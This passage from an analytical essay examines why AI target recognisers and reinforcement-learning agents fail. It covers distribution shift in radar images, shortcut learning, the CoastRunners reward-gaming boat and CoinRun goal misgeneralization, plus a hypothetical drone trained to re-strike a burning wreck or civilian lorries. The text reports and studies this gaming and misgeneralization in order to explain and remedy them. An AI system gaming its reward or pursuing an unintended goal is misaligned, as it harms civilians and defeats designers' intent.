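Another of Shaya's experiments simulates a library of reference images with a few gaps. The network was trained on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but had seen the other ten types only from 45 degrees away. It correctly identified 9 per cent of the images of those ten types, compared with 22 per cent when no type had any training images at the test angle. It mistook almost 90 per cent of the images of those ten for one of the other 30 types. The user would have had little warning, because accuracy on those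 30 was 69 per cent. All the vehicles were civilian. An army's library would be more likely to lack local buses and farm vehicles than enemy tanks, so the network could mistake a bus or farm vehicle for a tank.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be an image and y its correct label. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination occurs, and it equals both P(y|x)P(x) and P(x|y)P(y). Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which of these factors changes.

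| Kind of shift | What changes | Battlefield causes |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (covariate shift) | P(x), while each image keeps its correct label | Snow, a new sensor, a steeper angle, a tank with its turret blown off |
| Base rates (label shift) | P(y), while each class looks the same as before | Civilians return to a town, or fighters leave it |
| Relation between input and label (concept shift) | P(y\|x), so the same image now has a different correct label | The enemy disguises tanks as lorries, or captures tanks and uses them |

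Real events often fit more than one row. Camouflage netting that makes a tank look like nothing in the training data shifts the inputs, while a canvas cover that makes it look like a lorry means that what looks like a lorry may now be a tank. A burnt-out tank also gives an unfamiliar image, but a tank whose crew has just surrendered may look exactly as it did a minute earlier, although the law no longer allows an attack on the crew.

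The kinds of change also differ in what it takes to detect them. A rough count of who is in the area reveals a change in base rates. Unlabelled pictures can reveal a change in the inputs (the discussion of the Patriot missile returns to methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs). Detecting a change in the relation between image and label requires someone to find out what the objects really are.

### A bound on error in a new domain

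The computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 how these changes limit what a test score can guarantee. Call the tested conditions "old" and the conditions of use "new". For any classifier h from a given family, such as all the networks of one design, the error rates ε satisfy

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½d + λ.

The term ½d measures how different the two sets of images are. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often a pair disagrees about old images and how often it disagrees about new ones. The term λ is the lowest total error, ε_old + ε_new, that any single classifier in the family achieves.

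To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. If h is wrong about a new image, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two disagree, so ε_new(h) is at most ε_new(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on new images. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on old images by at most ½d. They disagree on an old image only if at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_old(h) + ε_old(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

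A developer can estimate ε_old(h), the error under the training conditions, from an ordinary test set. Estimating ½d, which measures how much the new images differ from the old ones, requires images from the new place but no labels. A reconnaissance flight might supply enough of them, although for a large network the estimate is often too large to be useful. Measuring λ, the combined error of the best single rule for both places, requires labelled images from the new place, and there usually are none before a first deployment. Assuming that λ is small means assuming that one rule would work well in both places.

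The results for the Chinese collection show how much can depend on the terms that a test set does not measure. In Shaya's scene test the error rate rose from 3.2 to 77.2 per cent, so ½d + λ must be at least 0.74. (The same proof works for 40 classes as for two.) Liu and colleagues also trained ConvNeXt on a random mixture of all the scenes, which allows a rough estimate of λ. That network made only 4 per cent errors on the remaining images, about a fifth of which came from the simple scenes. Even if all its errors were in the simple scenes, its error rate would have been 20 per cent there and zero in the cluttered ones, so λ is at most about 0.2 and ½d accounts for most of the 0.74. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because near-duplicate images appeared on both sides of the random split. Still, one network could apparently handle both kinds of scene, although training on open ground alone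 did not produce it, and labelled images from the cluttered scenes were needed to find this out.

### When most of what the weapon sees is civilian

As in the first section's example of tanks and trucks, a commander can work out in advance how a change in base rates will affect the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose a detector raises the alarm for 95 per cent of targets (its sensitivity) and 1 per cent of other objects (its false-positive rate). If half of 10,000 objects are targets, it raises 4,750 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so about 99 per cent of its alarms are correct. If one object in a hundred is a target, it raises 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only about 49 per cent are correct.

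If a detector has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, and a share π of objects are targets, the fraction of its alarms that are correct is sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)). Where one object in a hundred is a target, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000, for 95 per cent of its alarms to be correct. Demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 6,000 non-targets without a single false alarm, by the calculation in the first section.

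Test designers have long known that the share of targets in a test matters, but the range they test can be too narrow. Wise and colleagues' software came with ten ready-made test missions, including a "target-rich" one in which targets made up 60 per cent of the images and a "target-poor" one in which they made up 30 per cent. The detector above would be right in 99 per cent of its alarms in the first and 98 per cent in the second, so a tester who compared them would hardly notice a problem. No ready-made mission had a share of targets below 30 per cent, whereas on a road full of refugees the share might be well under 1 per cent.

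The formula holds only if s and f stay the same in the new place. If the unit has also moved from open ground into a town, the commander who corrects for the traffic is still using the wrong error rates.

### The Air Force's missile recogniser

In December 2021 the news site Defense One described a failure of this kind in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The article covered a recent test in which the US Air Force gave an experimental program data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own estimate was 90 per cent.

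The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, so the published account doesn't show how much of the loss was due to the angle, though people often retell the story as if it were only about that. The article calls the change a "subtle tweak", which is hard to reconcile with a different sensor and a view from overhead. It gives no sample size, and no accuracy figure for the original conditions. Simpson's "maybe about" also suggests an officer recalling a briefing. The story is good evidence that a recogniser can be badly wrong with high confidence, but the 25 per cent figure is too uncertain to use in calculations.

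The program's overconfidence may be more dangerous than its low accuracy. Engineers call a system calibrated if it is right about 90 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence. A user who trusted this program's scores would have expected 10 mistakes in 100 identifications and got about 75. A rule that allowed attacks only above, say, 80 per cent confidence might have screened out very few of those mistakes.

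Such scores can stay high partly because of how they are commonly computed. The network computes a number zᵢ for each label on its list, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), that always add up to 1. Unless the developers have provided for "none of these", softmax divides all the probability among the known labels even when an image is unlike anything in training, and one label may get most of it. Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot whose 2020 report the article cites, similarly attributed what she calls brittle AI to too much data from one vantage point and not enough from others.

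The Air Force could already measure this with software that Wise and colleagues' laboratory released in 2003. The software sorted a recogniser's answers into five groups by reported probability and compared each group's average probability with the actual share of targets in that group. This comparison needs labelled images from the new conditions, but armies rarely have many images of an adversary's missiles from every side. Artificial images can fill some of the gaps, though simulated data can differ from real data in important ways, as happened in the X-62A flights discussed later.

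### Do larger pretrained models help?

Developers now usually start with a pretrained model, a network that has already learned from a large general collection of images, and train it further on their own. They hope this broad experience makes the network less dependent on the details of one small collection. There is evidence for this with photographs. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021 and trained on images and captions from the internet, kept much more of its accuracy on sketches and unusual views than earlier networks did.

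For radar images, the benefit of pretraining depends on which conditions change. In Liu and colleagues' results, SARATR-X differs from HiViT in having been pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. This pretraining raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points after a change of band or polarization, but by less than 4 after a change of scene or of the side from which the radar saw the vehicle. In Shaya's tests, SARATR-X scored 16.8 per cent after a change of scene, against 22.8 per cent for ConvNeXt. Both models did badly in both studies, but Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, so the details of training probably determine which does better.

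Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trained a far larger model to identify MSTAR vehicles. It combines image recognition with a language model of about 7 billion weights, and it reached 98 per cent accuracy. But they used the usual split, training on images taken at 17 degrees and testing on images taken at 15, so the figure does not measure how well the model would perform under a real change of conditions. They also warn that their images come from two sites, which may skew the results.

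SARATR-X is tiny by 2026 standards, with at most 89 million weights, and a much larger model trained on far more radar data might do better. Its developers would still have to show that it does so in the conditions of use. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that if developers train a model on many kinds of terrain but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe, the adjustments may make it worse in the tropics, even though it was trained on tropical images too.

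Less evidence is available on drones in combat. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list several drones with AI capabilities as deployed, including Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Lancet, but their list does not include accuracy figures. Air Force Times quotes a Ukrainian weapon maker, Matviyuk, who considers autonomous targeting effective in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". This is a manufacturer's judgement and not a measurement. But although he has a reason to sell the technology, he implies that it is less useful against camouflaged targets, and the enemy decides whether to use camouflage.

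### What a commander could have foreseen

A commander might have a target recogniser that scored 99 per cent on the standard MSTAR test and want to use it in a town, viewing targets from a steep angle.

It was never possible to predict whether the recogniser would classify a particular image correctly. Even at 15 degrees, it gets about one image in a hundred wrong, and the score does not show which ones.

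On the statistical reading, the commander could have foreseen that the 99 per cent figure did not apply, but not what the right figure was. The change in angle is easy to detect because the aircraft records the angle. Shaya proposes comparing it with that of the nearest reference image for each candidate vehicle type and passing the image to an analyst when the difference is large. But similar changes in angle can reduce accuracy by very different amounts in different image collections. A 13-degree change made little difference in the MSTAR tests, while a 15-degree change reduced accuracy by about 30 percentage points in the Chinese collection. Testers could have measured the loss using labelled images from the steeper angle, which is how the Air Force discovered the loss in its missile program while the program was still experimental. To measure the effect of the town, they would have needed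 labelled images from that town or a very similar one. The commander could have estimated the effect of the civilian traffic, given a rough count and reliable error rates.

If a weapon's warhead, fuel and area of operation limit its effects, those limits hold regardless of its recognition scores. A confidence threshold does not provide such a limit, because the confidence score can be high when the answer is wrong. Software can restrict the viewing angle without anyone understanding the network, and engineers call the full set of such stated conditions an operational design domain. The viewing-angle restriction keeps the weapon in conditions where its measured error rate may still hold, but it does not cap the harm from a mistake. No one can write a similar restriction for a disguise that the enemy has not yet used.

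## Recognisers that learn the background instead of the target

Teachers of machine learning often tell a story about the US Army and a neural network for finding camouflaged tanks. In a common version, researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it sorted the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had taken all the tank photographs on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

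The story of a neural network that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned something else about the photographs is probably untrue. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern Branwen collected versions going back to 1992 but could not find an original source. The versions differ on whose tanks they were, whether they were photographed in sunshine, and whether the network had learned from clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. Branwen's best guess is that the story grew out of a question at a conference. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at the company Philco-Ford built a network that recognised tanks in aerial photographs. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk on such a network around then and suggesting that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not mention anyone checking. Kanal's group had already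 studied a filter that removes overall brightness, so Fredkin may well have been wrong.

Branwen quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, so the classifier learned to identify the insects by the bubbles. This is shortcut learning, or reliance on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Branwen considers the problem real but exaggerated, partly because developers now start from networks pretrained on large and varied collections, but the evidence from military radar is less reassuring.

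### Identifying a vehicle that is no longer in the picture

Recognisers score about 99 per cent on the standard test with the MSTAR radar images. According to Shaya, researchers showed in 2004 and 2005 that several methods owed their high scores to clutter, the radar echoes from the ground around the vehicle, because the same clutter appeared in the training and test images.

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues tested a trained network on images with parts blacked out. Blacking out the vehicle cut its accuracy from 98 per cent to 27 per cent, and blacking out the ground cut it almost as much, to 33 per cent. But the training images had no blacked-out areas, so some of the loss may be due to the altered images being unfamiliar.

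Shaya avoided this problem by training a separate network on each kind of masked image. In one kind, a blank square of 96 by 96 pixels covered the vehicle and left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network trained on these images still picked the right vehicle out of ten 73.3 per cent of the time. A smaller square gave almost the same result, so the information is not just in the ground right next to the vehicle.

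Shaya then repeated the test on the Chinese collection of 40 civilian vehicle types. Its vehicles are not always centred in the image, so the position of the blank square might reveal the vehicle type. As a control, Shaya gave another network only a map of where the square was.

| What the network saw in training and testing | MSTAR | Chinese collection, same scenes | Chinese collection, new scenes |
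|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and the ground next to it | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Position of the square only | not tested | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The first two columns of results show that the ground contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles. A network trained on whole images may not use this information, since the vehicle alone is also enough to identify it. The last column is better evidence that it does. In new scenes, a network that had never seen most of the background did 8 percentage points better than one that had, presumably because the background misled the second network.

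Still, the background cannot explain the whole failure in new scenes. The network that saw the vehicle and the ground next to it scored 94.7 per cent in the training scenes, and it also lost most of that accuracy in new ones. Some of that loss may again be due to the ground. The network saw a square 80 pixels wide, while the median box around a vehicle was only 45 pixels wide, so about two-thirds of a typical square was ground.

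In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used the Shapley value to measure how much the vehicle, its shadow and the ground each contributed to the network's score when it classified the vehicle. For the ground, this value is the average gain in the score from adding the ground to the image, taken over every order in which the three regions could be added. The team traced the ground's contribution partly to the data, because the clutter's texture and its strength relative to the vehicle were similar in the training and test images. Each vehicle may have stayed on its own patch of ground while the radar passed at both angles, but the details that would show whether it did are not public.

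### X-ray networks that read the lettering

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups announced networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a network from similar data. The 408 images of infected patients came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 images of uninfected patients came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

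DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen infected patient a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one, which is 0.5 for guessing. They report 0.992 on held-back images from the same sources as the training images and 0.76 on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, so the advantage over guessing fell by about half. They also trained networks on the Spanish images, where they expected fewer shortcuts because both groups of patients came from one region. Performance fell even further, from 0.995 to 0.70, when they tested these networks on the first collection.

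DeGrave and colleagues checked two other possible causes of this drop. Simpler networks did no better in the new hospitals. They also tried counting Spanish patients as infected only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in the image, but this did not help.

The researchers then tested a suspected shortcut directly. X-rays carry a marker that shows which side of the patient is which, and its style differed between the sources. They swapped the markers on an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The network's log odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to almost 50 per cent. The infected patient's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still corresponds to a probability of nearly 99 per cent.

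As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. The reported p-values imply that about four of these swaps raised the uninfected patient's score by more than the marker did, and that none lowered the infected patient's score by more. The test used a single pair of images, but maps of the pixels that most influenced the network often highlighted the markers in other images too.

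DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Why training finds shortcuts and ordinary tests miss them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains the mechanism with a toy example, a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always in the other two corners. The network could therefore get the right answer from shape, the number of white pixels, or location. People would use shape, but the network learned to use location, and it did no better than guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other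 corners.

Holding back part of the collection for testing does not help, because the held-back images follow the same pattern. Suppose a good rule f and a shortcut g give the same answer for every image the collection process can produce. They will then have the same error rate on any test set from that process, however large. If they instead disagree on one image in 1,000, a test set the size of MSTAR's, with 3,203 images, contains about three on which they differ, and a developer would probably take three errors for noise.

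Which rule a network learns depends on its architecture, the data, the loss function and the training procedure. Geirhos and colleagues say that the usual loss function encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple rule that works. This loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label, and the push to raise that label's score is 1 − p. The push therefore falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. If the ground alone has already brought p to 0.99, little pressure remains to learn what a gun barrel looks like.

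Geirhos and colleagues go further and conclude that networks always learn the easiest solution. That seems too strong, since the X-ray networks sometimes responded to the lungs, and real networks often use a mixture of good and bad clues. But Geirhos and colleagues are right that more data rarely removes a shortcut. For example, another 10,000 pictures of stars in the same two corners would only reinforce it.

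### Tests that can reveal a shortcut

To expose a shortcut, a tester has to break the link between the suspect feature and the right answer. Masking does this by removing the feature. Swapping puts a vehicle on another vehicle's background or, as in the X-ray study, moves a marker to another patient. Shaya cites a study in which accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50 and 60 per cent after the researchers swapped the clutter in the test images. Shaya's two main masking controls take only two extra training runs.

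Testing a recogniser on data from another site can reveal that it relies on a link nobody has thought of, but only if that link is absent at the new site. DeGrave and colleagues found that infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in the images in both of their collections, so a network that relied on position could do well in a new hospital for the wrong reason. Armies could easily make the same mistake with a second test range if soldiers park tanks in the open and lorries along the road at both ranges.

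Masking and swapping can only test for a shortcut that someone already suspects. Blacking out the ground, for example, will not reveal that a network recognises a tank by fuel drums that happened to be on every tank in the collection. Some methods search more widely. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to turn images of uninfected patients into convincing images of infected ones, and looked at what it changed. It altered the lungs much as a radiologist would expect, but also frequently added or removed markers and changed the edges of the image.

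A person still has to judge which of these changes are medically irrelevant. That is easy with a letter on an X-ray but much harder with radar images. Belloni and colleagues note that an untrained person cannot tell one target from another in such images. Dietterich's advice was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". For a weapon, that would mean moving the vehicles between parking places while collecting the images.

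### Shortcuts in current models

Pretraining on radar images has not solved the problem. The pretrained SARATR-X identified vehicles from the background alone more accurately than Shaya's ordinary network, scoring 79.2 against 73.3 per cent on MSTAR and 67.5 against 63.3 per cent on the Chinese collection. The two performed almost equally on whole images, so the standard score would not reveal this difference. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, but the result shows only that it can extract more from the background when it has no other information. Shaya suggests that pretraining taught the model to represent terrain well, but did not test this.

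Models that combine vision and language have similar problems with photographs. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) introduced a benchmark that tests large models of this kind for misleading associations in real-world images. Extra training on artificial examples helped the models handle unfamiliar kinds of association but worsened their overall performance, which suggests that some of their ordinary success depends on shortcuts. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses a related failure, in which a model reports an absent object because that object usually appears against a similar background. For a weapon, this would mean a false alarm over an empty field or a civilian object.

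### Who could have known

If an attack goes wrong because of a shortcut, the state responsible may argue that nobody could have foreseen it. That argument is weaker than it would be for a new enemy disguise, which does not exist until the enemy uses it. The shortcut has been in the weapon since training ended. If the developers froze the weights, it is the same in every copy, and testers can look for it before launch. Radar engineers have known about the background clutter problem for more than twenty years. An Article 36 legal reviewer could ask how well the recogniser does with the vehicle removed.

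Most of this foresight is available to developers, testers and reviewers. A commander who is given only a score of 99 per cent cannot discover the shortcut by looking at the weapon. Since the proportionality rule judges commanders by the information they had, such a commander might act lawfully even though the state's review was inadequate.

A reasonable tester might not think of a shortcut that a test could have found, even if it seems obvious in hindsight. Dietterich is an expert and still missed the bubbles until he saw a map of which parts of the image the network relied on. Failing to foresee the shortcut is therefore a fairly good excuse for something as odd as bubbles, but a poor one for the ground under a vehicle or the site where the images were taken. The argument that the shortcut was harmless until the surroundings changed is also weak, because armies expect to fight in places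 other than their test ranges.

Once testers have found a shortcut, they can predict where the recogniser is likely to fail as well as its average error rate. If it relies on tree lines to identify tanks, it will probably mistake lorries parked under trees for tanks. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from wooded roads where civilians take shelter, and a reviewer can refuse to approve it for such places.

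## Game-playing agents that pursued the wrong goal

An image recogniser that relies on the wrong clue mislabels a picture. A program that also chooses actions can make a similar mistake and then carry out a long series of skilful moves towards something its designers did not want. The clearest experiments use video games, because researchers can see exactly what earned a reward, replay every run and change one thing at a time. In a boat race and a running game, capable agents did not pursue the intended goal, for different reasons, and a weapon developer would need a different remedy for each.

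### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players usually try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

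The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timing each lap to hit all three just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, yet it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

This is specification gaming, or scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. The training algorithm worked correctly, in that it raised the expected reward. Someone who saw only the benchmark score would have concluded that the agent raced better than people do, though watching a run would have revealed the problem at once. An army that accepted a weapon based on its training score could make the same mistake.

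OpenAI commented that such behaviour "contravenes the basic engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable". The boat may have been quite reliable at collecting points, and somebody who had seen it circle could have predicted that it would circle again. But nobody at OpenAI had predicted before training began that it would circle.

### How far a better reward can help

DeepMind (2020) treats the points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, an extra reward along the way that makes a long task easier to learn. Without one, an agent might never reach the finish by chance, and so would have nothing to learn from. But a shaping reward can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based.

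In a potential-based scheme, the designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), such as the boat's progress along the course, and rewards a move from s to s′ with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over T moves, the discounted rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the intermediate terms cancel. If γ = 1, a boat that returns to where it started gets zero total reward for the lap. If γ is less than 1, the first term shrinks towards zero in a long run and the second is the same whatever the boat does, so these rewards cannot make circling better than racing. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the boat kept the points from every lap.

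This protects against bad shaping, but the designer still has to get the reward for the final outcome right. OpenAI suggested learning the goal from people instead, through demonstrations or feedback, and thought that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. It also suggested inferring a reward from many similar games, but warned that an agent that had learned from racing games that leaving the road carries only a small penalty might assume the same in a setting where the consequences were more serious.

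*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that there is a limit to what careful design can achieve. Call a written reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise the written total while lowering the total the designer really cares about. If the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose partly at random, a pair of rewards has this property only if one of them is constant. (The exception is the trivial case in which both rank all policies in the same order.)

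The reason is geometric. A policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for every action in every situation, each multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there. Plotting expected reward against these frequencies therefore gives a flat, tilted surface for each reward function. If two surfaces tilt in different directions, some small change in the frequencies will always raise one expected reward and lower the other.

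The theorem proves that harmful steps exist, but it does not prove that training will find one. It also does not apply to a finite list of policies, for which useful unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist. A developer who let training choose only among ten approved attack patterns could compare all 45 pairs and check that the written reward never scored the worse pattern higher. This restriction would sacrifice much of the flexibility that makes learning attractive.

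### A runner that ignored the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which the character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, so the scoring rewarded exactly what the researchers intended. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. Each training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

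The researchers then put the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The agents had learned from the 100,000 layouts to cope with almost any arrangement of obstacles, but the position of the coin had never varied.

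In further experiments, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in some of the training levels. Moving it in only 2 per cent of them greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more helped further. An agent that could not see the coin would still sometimes run into it by accident, so they compared the results with a baseline for such an agent. Even agents that had trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline, so they may not have ignored it completely. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, suggests that the agent in its own replication had a small advantage simply because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck.

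*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the training differently, by placing the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level. The agent then collected coins anywhere at test time. Variation helped less in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. Their agent had learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner when they moved the cheese. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. A weapon developer therefore can't treat 2 per cent as a general rule.

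### What the agents had learned instead

The CoinRun agents had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated the remaining reward. On 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the actor continued through the wall all 114 times the agent reached it.

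The critic had apparently learned to value the wall and the actor to move right, although both were trained on the same levels. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate would have been high at the end of a level whether or not the agent had left the coin behind, so a developer could not have relied on it to detect this failure in the field.

Sometimes the training does not determine a right answer. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The training had not indicated whether the designers cared about colour or shape. The agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did.

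Langosco and colleagues give a network's "goal" a testable meaning by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ. Either the path came from a program steering towards some objective, or it came from a device with fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low but the path is more probable under the first explanation than the second, i.e. p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

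They checked this definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they generated by rule. For paths that led to the goal's old location, −log p was 14.1 for the agent explanation and 30 for the device explanation, which makes the agent explanation about 8 million times more probable. For paths that wandered at random after a change of starting point, the device explanation was about 20 times more probable. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible for larger systems, so an investigator examining a real weapon would have to judge from its behaviour whether it had pursued the wrong goal or had simply performed badly.

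### Why the remedies differ

| | CoastRunners | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Written reward | Points for targets along the route | 10 points for the coin |
| Did it match what the designers wanted? | No | Yes |
| What the agent did | Circled in a lagoon | Ran to the end of the level |
| Score on the written reward | 20% above human players | High in training, low once the coin moved |
| When the failure appeared | In training | Only in levels unlike the training levels |
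| Most direct remedy | A different reward | Different training levels |

In CoastRunners, the highest-scoring policy raced badly, so changing the reward changes which policy training favors. In CoinRun, running to the end and going to the coin both earned 10 points on every training level the agent completed. Training adjusts the network's weights only in response to rewards, and these were equal, so only the network's tendency to learn some rules more easily than others could determine which one it learned.

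A more carefully designed reward would not have helped. If the coin had been worth 1,000 points, an agent following either rule would have scored 1,000. A penalty for running past the coin would never have applied, because the coin stood against the end wall. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels separates the rules. Ignoring obstacles and lucky hits, an agent following the coin rule averages 10 points a level, and one following the end-of-level rule averages 9.8. The average difference is small, but the agents' scores differ in about 2,000 of the 100,000 levels.

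The written reward can also help an investigator after an accident. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that games its reward scores highly on it, while an agent that has learned a different goal scores poorly. If the developer can replay the accident in the simulator and compute the reward, the score should usually show whether to look for the fault in the reward or the training scenarios.

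For the purposes of legal responsibility, I think CoinRun's specification was faulty too, because the developer chooses the training levels as well as the reward. In practice, it still matters which of the two was at fault, because rewriting the reward won't fix a failure like CoinRun's.

*CoinRun* proposes another remedy, a method called ACE. The agent continued training on levels where the coin had moved, without reward information from those levels, and then generalised correctly. Like the use of unlabelled reconnaissance images discussed earlier, ACE requires data from the new conditions but does not require anyone to label it. A weapon would need further training on data from the theatre of war, and legal reviewers would then have to assess a modified system.

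### A drone rewarded for destroyed launchers

Suppose a developer uses a simulator to train a drone that carries four small missiles to hunt mobile rocket launchers. The drone earns 10 points for each launcher destroyed, and the simulator counts a launcher as destroyed whenever a missile hits one that is giving off heat. A burning wreck also gives off heat, so hitting it again counts as another kill. After its first kill, the drone has three missiles left. Firing all three at the wreck would earn it 30 points, while searching for other launchers would destroy 1.5 more on average and earn 15.

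Training will therefore favour attacking the wreck. In a war, this would waste missiles and could kill wounded crew members, whom the law protects, or the medics treating them. The test report would look excellent, with an average of 40 points per successful flight instead of 25. Once someone notices the problem, it is simple to fix by having the simulator award points only once for each launcher. Further hits on the wreck then score nothing, and searching is the better choice.

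Suppose the developer has made that correction and also subtracts 100 points for every civilian vehicle hit. The reward now matches what the developer wants. But every simulated scenario has one launcher, parked off the road under trees, and one civilian lorry, driving on the road. The drone could learn to attack launchers, or it could learn to attack any large vehicle parked off the road, and it would earn 10 points either way. In the war zone, lorry drivers park under trees to hide from drones, so a drone that had learned the second rule would attack their lorries.

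The table shows the average points per scenario for each rule. In the lower two rows, the developer has swapped the positions of the launcher and the lorry in 2 per cent of scenarios.

| Training scenarios | Penalty per civilian vehicle | Attack launchers | Attack large vehicles parked off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher always off the road | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Launcher always off the road | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
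| Positions swapped in 2% | 100 | 10 | 7.8 |
| Positions swapped in 2% | 1,000 | 10 | −10.2 |

A penalty for harming civilians, however large, has no effect until a training scenario triggers it. After that, its size matters a lot. A reviewer who reads only the reward function and sees a heavy penalty for hitting civilian vehicles could be badly misled. The reviewer also needs to know how often the drone incurred the penalty in training, and in what circumstances.

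*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes similar scenarios. In one, a system tasked with reducing the sound of gunfire attacks construction sites and fireworks. In another, a surveillance drone meant to track enemy movements starts following aid convoys. The gunfire case clearly illustrates a bad proxy. The convoy case might just be misidentification, which would call for a better recogniser rather than different training goals. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and the white paper reports no experiments.

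Colijn and Podar also argue that existing frameworks cannot predict or prevent such loopholes. This claim is too pessimistic about the wreck, which testers would discover by watching a few simulated flights. It is more convincing about the lorries, because the developer has to notice that the simulator always parks them in the same places before varying where they park. Developers of learned air-combat programs also write rewards for simulated fights, and they face the same questions.

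### The 2023 story of a drone that attacked its operator

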